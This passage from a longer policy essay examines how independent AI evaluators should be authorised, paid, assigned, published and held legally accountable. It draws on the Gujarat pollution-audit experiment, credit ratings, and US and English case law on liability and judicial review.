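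The same year, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. A median of 53 per cent trusted the European Union, 37 per cent the United States and 27 per cent China. An American body that expects the rest of the world to rely on its approvals would therefore start at a disadvantage, even if its tests were good.

Neither poll measures whether people would accept a decision that went against them. A more useful survey would describe an evaluator that delays a popular product, randomly vary who pays and who appointed the evaluator, and ask respondents whether the delay should stand.

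### Whether legitimacy needs a statute

A statute alone doesn't make a body's authority legitimate. The G-BA has had one for years, and German lawyers still dispute its right to bind patients. Legislators can also write a mandate so vague that a body's members make the political choices themselves.

Whether an evaluation body needs a statute depends on what it does. METR doesn't need one to publish a test of a public model, because readers can judge the work. A private standard can also gain authority while companies remain free to ignore it, as the Forest Stewardship Council's did. Scharpf observes that private associations either have limited powers, which depend on voluntary compliance, or rely on the state's laws and enforcement. A body that wants to compel access to a developer's records, or decide what risk other people must accept, is in the second group, and those people are entitled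 to ask which elected officials gave it that power.

A developer's contract or pledge can't justify an evaluation body's powers to people who didn't agree to it. An executive order is better, since voters chose the president, but a single official can change it without public debate. A democracy therefore seems to need a statute to grant such powers, except perhaps in an emergency too sudden for the legislature to act.

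In the hypothetical case, an evaluator without statutory authority gives the developer a strong reason to wait, but only because of its evidence. If a second competent evaluator had found the safeguards adequate, the developer could reasonably weigh the two reports and go ahead. If Congress had banned the release of models that someone without specialist training could use to attack a hospital, and had given an agency the power to apply that ban, the developer ought to wait even if it thought the agency had misread the tests, as long as it could appeal. The delay would make the patient in Munich safer, but the patient would have had no part in choosing the rule and no way to object if Congress had made it too weak.

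## Who pays, who chooses and who reviews the evaluator

The developer's duty to wait for an appeal makes sense only if somebody tested its model honestly. In most of the arrangements and bills described so far, the developer chooses and pays that tester. California Assemblymember Rebbecca Bauer-Kahan, whose AB 1405 set up the state's registry of AI auditors, pointed out this conflict of interest in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes the same criticism of licensed verifiers. A licence may show that a verifier is competent, but the developer can still pick the most lenient one.

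Payment can bias an assessment even without a bribe. An evaluator that hopes for another contract has a reason to describe a flaw mildly or accept a narrow scope. A developer can also offer so little money or time that the evaluator has to skip tests. Credit ratings show a similar pattern, because companies that borrow money usually pay for their own ratings. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake.

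This bias mostly affects favorable findings. An evaluator that reports a serious flaw in a paying client's model acts against its own financial interest, so that finding deserves more trust than a clean report.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to reduce the bias comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state's more polluting plants have had to hire private auditors, who measure pollution on three visits a year and report to the plant and the state's pollution control board. The rules looked strict. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for only three years in a row, and the board could bar auditors who filed false reports.

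Nevertheless, regulators, auditors and plants all told Duflo and colleagues that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors therefore probably skipped some measurements.

In 2009 and 2010, the researchers and the board ran a trial of a different system with all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts.

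1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

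Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old system. The auditors had reported that 7 per cent of readings for soot and dust from boiler chimneys were above the legal limit, but the colleges found 59 per cent above it. The auditors had reported 73 per cent of these readings as just below the limit, compared with 19 per cent in the colleges' checks. Across all pollutants, the auditors had falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as legal.

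The new system reduced these false reports by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from using better firms. Auditors under the new system still reported 39 per cent of their soot and dust readings as just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the colleges' checks, so some false reporting continued.

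Average pollution was also lower under the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Part of this difference comes from a few very high readings at plants under the old system, and limiting their influence reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed.

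The board's penalties probably explain why. The board threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in over 70 per cent of cases when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent when it was less than one and a half times the limit.

Because the researchers introduced the reforms as a package, they can't say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own. The researchers estimate costs of about $1,300 per plant and benefits of about $7,300, but call both figures tentative.

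Another part of the project doubled government inspections from two to four a year. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) give preliminary results in a companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*. Inspectors cited more violations, but pollution didn't fall significantly. The researchers suggest that inspections had little effect because any penalty was still several steps away.

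### What carries over to AI

The same conflict of interest arises with AI evaluators, since developers can shop for a lenient one just as factories did. The Gujarat results also suggest that certificates and the threat of disqualification, which California's law relies on, do little if nobody checks the evaluator's work.

Repeat checks are easier for AI in one respect, because a second team can test exactly the same version of a model, while a factory's waste water changes from day to day. But the results are harder to compare. When two laboratories disagree about a water sample, at least one has made a mistake, whereas a second team that gets past a safeguard the first team couldn't may just have had more skill or time. An accuracy bonus could even do harm by encouraging evaluators to run the tests they expect others to run, even though unusual attacks often reveal the worst flaws.

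Random assignment also works better with a large pool. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year and 34 in the second. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers and few evaluators that can test their models in depth, so each evaluator would expect to work with the same developer again. Gujarat's auditors spent about three days a year at each plant, but an AI evaluator may need weeks to learn how a company's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year when getting to know a client takes a lot of work.

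The most important difference is that the Gujarat board could close a factory. Most AI evaluators report to nobody with comparable power, so a fairer way of choosing them might produce more honest reports without making the models safer. Roughly 30 per cent of the Gujarat plants submitted no audit in a given year, even though the board could legally close them for it. A larger share of developers would probably stay out of a voluntary AI scheme, particularly those with the most to hide.

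### Remedies for dependence

The simplest remedy is to forbid fees that depend on the result, as SB 813 does, but an evaluator that wants its contract renewed still has a reason to please the developer. Compulsory rotation addresses that incentive, but Gujarat's three-year limit didn't keep its auditors honest, probably because a reputation for leniency could help an auditor win the next client. In AI, rotation would also discard much of what an evaluator had learned about a developer's systems.

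A pooled fund keeps an evaluator's income from depending on any single developer. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that an independent non-profit run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, partly to avoid the antitrust problems that arise when competitors pool money. The fund would accept only evaluators with good internal security and a record of red-teaming. Most evaluators are non-profits, so they need the money. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that nobody has settled how to pay for the work the companies have promised to allow.

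Even when a shared pool pays for evaluations, a developer that chooses its own evaluator can pick a lenient one. Contributors to a voluntary pool can also threaten to stop paying. A compulsory levy removes that threat, but only a legislature can impose one. Public companies in the United States already pay a levy for the board that inspects their auditors, though each company still hires its own auditor.

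The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) combines several of these ideas. Congress would create a federal clearinghouse that accredits auditors against minimum standards and oversees them directly. Developers that opt in would pay a fee to finance the audits, and the clearinghouse would assign the auditors. This is close to the Gujarat system, and the experiment there suggests that the clearinghouse should also have a second team repeat a sample of the tests.

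The opt-in fee is the weakest part of the plan. A developer that dislikes its auditor's report could withdraw and stop paying, so the clearinghouse would have a reason to keep large clients happy. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, which the Federation of American Scientists itself cites as a threat to agencies' independence, an administration might also steer a friendly auditor towards a developer it favoured. A public lottery among qualified auditors would make this harder, although officials would still control the list.

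In 2010 the Senate voted to have a board assign credit rating agencies to certain complex securities, because the agencies had given high ratings to mortgage investments that later collapsed. The final law required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea first, and the commission never adopted it. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired its auditor. A similar proposal for AI would likely meet strong resistance from developers and from evaluators with good commercial relationships.

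Direct public evaluation would remove the developer from both decisions. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compared nine auditing regimes, including those for aircraft, nuclear cybersecurity, medical software, radio devices and company accounts. Public bodies did more of the auditing themselves where failures could badly harm outsiders, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive, claims were expensive to check and a few companies dominated the market.

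1. Decide whether the audit is critical, which depends mainly on those risks, the cost of checking claims and the sensitivity of the information. Critical audits need an auditor whom the company doesn't choose.
2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access for the work, or could build them efficiently. A large number of routine audits favours private firms.
3. Choose the type of auditor whose independence and resources fit the answers.

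Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in testing advanced AI for critical risks when the tests need access to a model's inner workings. Private firms under public oversight could audit a company's governance and security and run standard tests that need only a model's answers. OpenAI's agreements do almost the reverse by assigning some of the most sensitive work to private evaluators that OpenAI selected.

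The study doesn't show that the existing regimes work well. It assumes that a regime works better if it suits its industry, and some of its measures are rough, such as counting news search results to estimate public concern. More usefully, it warns that a public body in a jurisdiction as large as the United States would need hundreds of auditing staff, many of them technical specialists. The US government's evaluator has fewer than 200 staff in all, according to The Next Web.

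AI Frontiers would instead require developers to buy liability insurance, so that insurers risk their own money on their assessments. An insurer that underestimates a danger loses money, which gives it a better incentive to judge the risk accurately than a fee gives an auditor. But insurers also compete for customers. They cap their payouts too, so they would have little reason to study harm beyond the cap, where the worst AI catastrophes would fall.

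Even an independent evaluator can assess the wrong things, so the scope of an assessment shouldn't be left to the developer either. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. Jefferson Public Radio reports that California's governor has asked a group of experts to advise on standards for an adequate audit.

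The strongest arrangement for the few most capable models would combine a compulsory levy, a public body that sets the scope of evaluations and assigns evaluators for a few years at a time, and government staff who repeat some of the tests. Until Congress acts, developers could get part of the benefit by letting an outside non-profit choose their evaluators and hold the money.

### Who decides what the public reads

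An evaluator can test independently and still have little influence if the developer controls its report. In its September letter, the AI Evaluator Forum accepts redactions only for a limited time and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. The Forum also says evaluators should be able to speak to a company's board without management filtering what they say, describe their access and the terms of their work, and report disagreements with the company or with one another.

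According to an opinion column in the Financial Express, Anthropic's Dario Amodei has argued that evaluators should publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI has called for editorial independence. But the columnist suspects that both companies want final control over what the public learns.

The main dispute is over how much can be redacted and who decides. The Forum would allow redaction only for its listed reasons, while OpenAI's agreement with Transluce allows it for non-public information in general. Almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so a rule that broad could allow the evidence for an embarrassing conclusion to be removed while leaving the conclusion in place.

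Evaluators have good reason to withhold the details of an attack until the developer fixes the weakness, and possibly afterwards if other models share it. Software researchers often give a company about 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish. That practice is a useful guide, but some weaknesses in AI models take longer to fix, and a developer can't repair copies of a model that other people have downloaded.

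The column proposes that an independent reviewer with security expertise decide what to withhold. The public version would still include the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for any redactions and a note of any serious disagreement. The developer could correct errors and supply more evidence, but it couldn't block the report just for disliking the wording. This seems right, provided the reviewer has a deadline. Otherwise a developer could keep a finding unpublished by sending the reviewer one objection after another.

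Control over publication matters less if the developer can punish the evaluator later. The AI Evaluator Forum therefore wants evaluators to be protected from retaliatory lawsuits and to keep their funding after an unflattering report. Employees who talk to evaluators may need protection too. CNBC reports that two of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Either way, other employees may now be more cautious about what they tell an evaluator.

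### A developer, a competitor or a victim in court

Evaluators make mistakes, and protecting them from pressure shouldn't prevent developers from challenging their findings. A developer that believes an evaluator has wrongly failed its model can look first to its contract with the evaluator. An ordinary service contract requires the evaluator to use reasonable skill and care, and the developer could claim its losses if the evaluator didn't, though these contracts often cap damages at a modest sum. If a clearinghouse assigned and paid the evaluator, the developer might have no contract with the evaluator, so the statute would have to provide another way to appeal.

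A developer could also sue over a false public statement about its product, but such cases are hard to win in US courts. Bose sued the publisher of *Consumer Reports* over a 1970 review that criticised how its loudspeaker reproduced the sound of instruments. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled against Bose because it hadn't proved that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. An honest evaluator would probably win on the same ground. But the ruling came 14 years after the review, and a small non-profit might not survive the cost of defending itself. Many states have laws that let defendants end weak lawsuits of this kind early and recover their legal fees, which gives evaluators some of the protection the Forum wants.

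Competitors have fewer options, since they generally can't sue an evaluator for being too lenient with a rival. If the rival misleads customers when it advertises the assessment, a competitor that loses sales can sue the rival for false advertising. If a group of companies rigs the test, the competitor may have an antitrust claim, as Hydrolevel did over the boiler code.

Injured people would have to show that the evaluator owed them a duty of care even though they had no contract with it. American courts have been cautious about finding such a duty when the loss is purely financial. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender relied on a careless audit of a company that turned out to be insolvent. New York's highest court rejected the lender's negligence claim because otherwise a single mistake could expose an accountant to unlimited claims from strangers.

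Courts are more willing to protect people from physical injury. In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher* (1967), a federal court in Delaware let a claim go ahead against Underwriters' Laboratories, a private testing body, after an extinguisher whose design it had approved exploded. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeals court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the magazine that had given the shoes its seal of approval. A patient hurt in an AI-enabled attack could rely on these cases if an evaluator had carelessly declared the model safe. The patient would have a weaker case if the evaluator had only reported test results to the developer, which then made its own decision.

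Even a successful claim might produce little money, because most evaluators couldn't pay the damages from a disaster. The NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, suggests that independent evaluation may depend partly on whether auditors face liability, and it supports having legal experts study the subject together. The threat of a lawsuit makes evaluators more careful, but too much liability would drive them out of business or make them fill their reports with disclaimers. A statute could require evaluators to carry insurance and cap their liability for honest mistakes. That would be better than the FRONTIER Act's shield, which protects careless verifiers almost as well as careful ones.

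Suing a government evaluator is different because federal law bars most claims over officials' policy judgements. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), however, the Supreme Court allowed a claim by the family of a baby who caught polio from a vaccine. The family alleged that officials had licensed the vaccine without receiving safety data that the rules required, and the Court reasoned that officials had no discretion to ignore a mandatory rule. A public AI evaluator would therefore be easier to sue if its statute required specific tests.

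### The immunity of self-regulatory organisations

Courts have made self-regulatory organisations (SROs) in the securities industry immune from lawsuits for damages over how they carry out their regulatory duties under the securities laws. Contract evaluators lack this protection. In *DL Capital Group v. Nasdaq* (2005), a federal appeals court applied the immunity even to a claim of fraud over how Nasdaq announced it was cancelling trades.

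The immunity covers only regulatory work. In *Weissman v. NASD* (2007), another appeals court let an investor sue over advertisements in which Nasdaq had promoted shares in WorldCom, which later collapsed in an accounting scandal. An AI SRO could probably claim immunity for failing a model under a statutory rule, but not for advertising that its members' models are safe.

Judges created this immunity, but it depends on legislation, because the SRO is doing a job that Congress would otherwise have given to an agency. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, couldn't obtain it by calling itself a regulator. The usual justification for the immunity is that anyone the SRO punishes can appeal, as brokers can from FINRA to the SEC and then to a court. People whom the SRO fails to protect have no such appeal, so immunity from their claims is much harder to justify.

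### Judicial review of private bodies

In judicial review, a judge decides whether a body acted lawfully, fairly and rationally, but doesn't redo the body's assessment. English courts have extended judicial review to some private bodies, including the Panel on Take-overs and Mergers, an association that London's financial institutions had set up to police company takeovers. The Panel had no statutory powers, and companies hadn't agreed to its rules by contract. Datafin, which was bidding for a printing company, complained that a rival bidder had broken the Panel's code. The Panel rejected the complaint.

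In *R v Panel on Take-overs and Mergers, ex parte Datafin* (1987), the Court of Appeal held that judges could review the Panel's decisions because it performed a public function. The government had chosen to rely on the Panel instead of legislating, and companies had to obey it in practice. Datafin still lost, because the Panel had done nothing unlawful. The judges added that they would normally let a Panel decision stand and give guidance for future cases, because takeovers have to proceed without waiting for a court ruling. Parliament gave the Panel a statutory basis in 2006.

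Later cases limited this principle. In 1992 the Court of Appeal refused to review the Jockey Club's disqualification of the Aga Khan's racehorse, because he had agreed to the club's rules and the club wasn't part of a system of government regulation. *R (Holmcroft Properties) v KPMG* (2018) is closer to AI evaluation. Barclays had agreed with its regulator to compensate businesses it had mis-sold financial products to, and it hired KPMG to check that each offer was fair. Barclays couldn't make an offer without KPMG's approval. The Court of Appeal still held that a dissatisfied customer couldn't seek judicial review of KPMG, largely because KPMG's role came from a contract with the bank.

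An evaluator hired by a developer is therefore probably not subject to judicial review in England, even if a regulator has approved the arrangement. A private standards body of the kind Demis Hassabis proposes might be, if British ministers relied on it instead of legislating. The UK's AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so its decisions are subject to judicial review in the ordinary way.

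The United States has no close equivalent to *Datafin*. The federal statute on judicial review covers agencies, and the constitutional right to due process applies only to government bodies and private parties that courts treat as part of the government. Some courts do require basic fairness from private gatekeepers. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that a private accreditor owed fair procedures to a massage school that had lost the accreditation it needed to receive federal student aid. But the court deferred heavily to the accreditor's judgement and overturned the school's victory at trial. An AI developer that couldn't sell a model without a private certificate could similarly argue that the certifier owed it fair procedures.

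People who fear harm have the hardest time getting a court to review an agency's inaction. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from executing people with drugs it had approved only for medical purposes. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that courts generally can't review a decision not to enforce the law unless a statute gives them a standard to apply. A hospital that wanted an agency to stop a dangerous model would face the same obstacle.

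| Challenger | Possible routes under existing US law | What only a statute can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Developer whose model failed | A contract claim; a claim over a knowingly or recklessly false statement; fair procedure from some private gatekeepers | A retest by another evaluator and an appeal to an agency, both with deadlines |
| Competitor | An antitrust claim over a rigged standard; a false advertising claim against the rival | A right to see and contest the criteria, and to object to a rival's certificate |
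| Injured person | A negligence claim against the evaluator or developer | Compulsory insurance or a compensation fund |
| Person who fears harm | Almost nothing before the harm occurs | A right to warn the agency and receive a reasoned answer that a court can review |

### A second opinion before the release

In the hypothetical case, the developer chose and paid the evaluator that got past its safeguards. Suppose the developer now hires a second evaluator, which works for three days and reports finding no way past them. The developer cites this report as a reason to release the model on time. But the second result doesn't invalidate the first, and the developer chose the second evaluator when it badly wanted a different answer.

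A clearinghouse could assign the second team itself and have it test the developer's objection that no ordinary attacker could use the first evaluator's methods. The team could recruit people with ordinary programming skills, tell them which public tools exist and see how far they get in two or three days. If several succeed, the objection fails. If none do, the objection is stronger, though a patient attacker could spend more than three days.

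A lawsuit would help neither side much, because no court could decide the technical dispute within the week. A judge who followed *Datafin* would probably leave the evaluator's decision in place and correct any mistake only for future cases. That would be tolerable if the decision had delayed the release by a month, but much less so if a mistaken approval had put the model on sale. The hospitals have the strongest interest in contesting an approval, but under most confidentiality terms they wouldn't know that anyone had found a flaw. A statute that gave them a right to object would also have to require someone to tell them about flaws.
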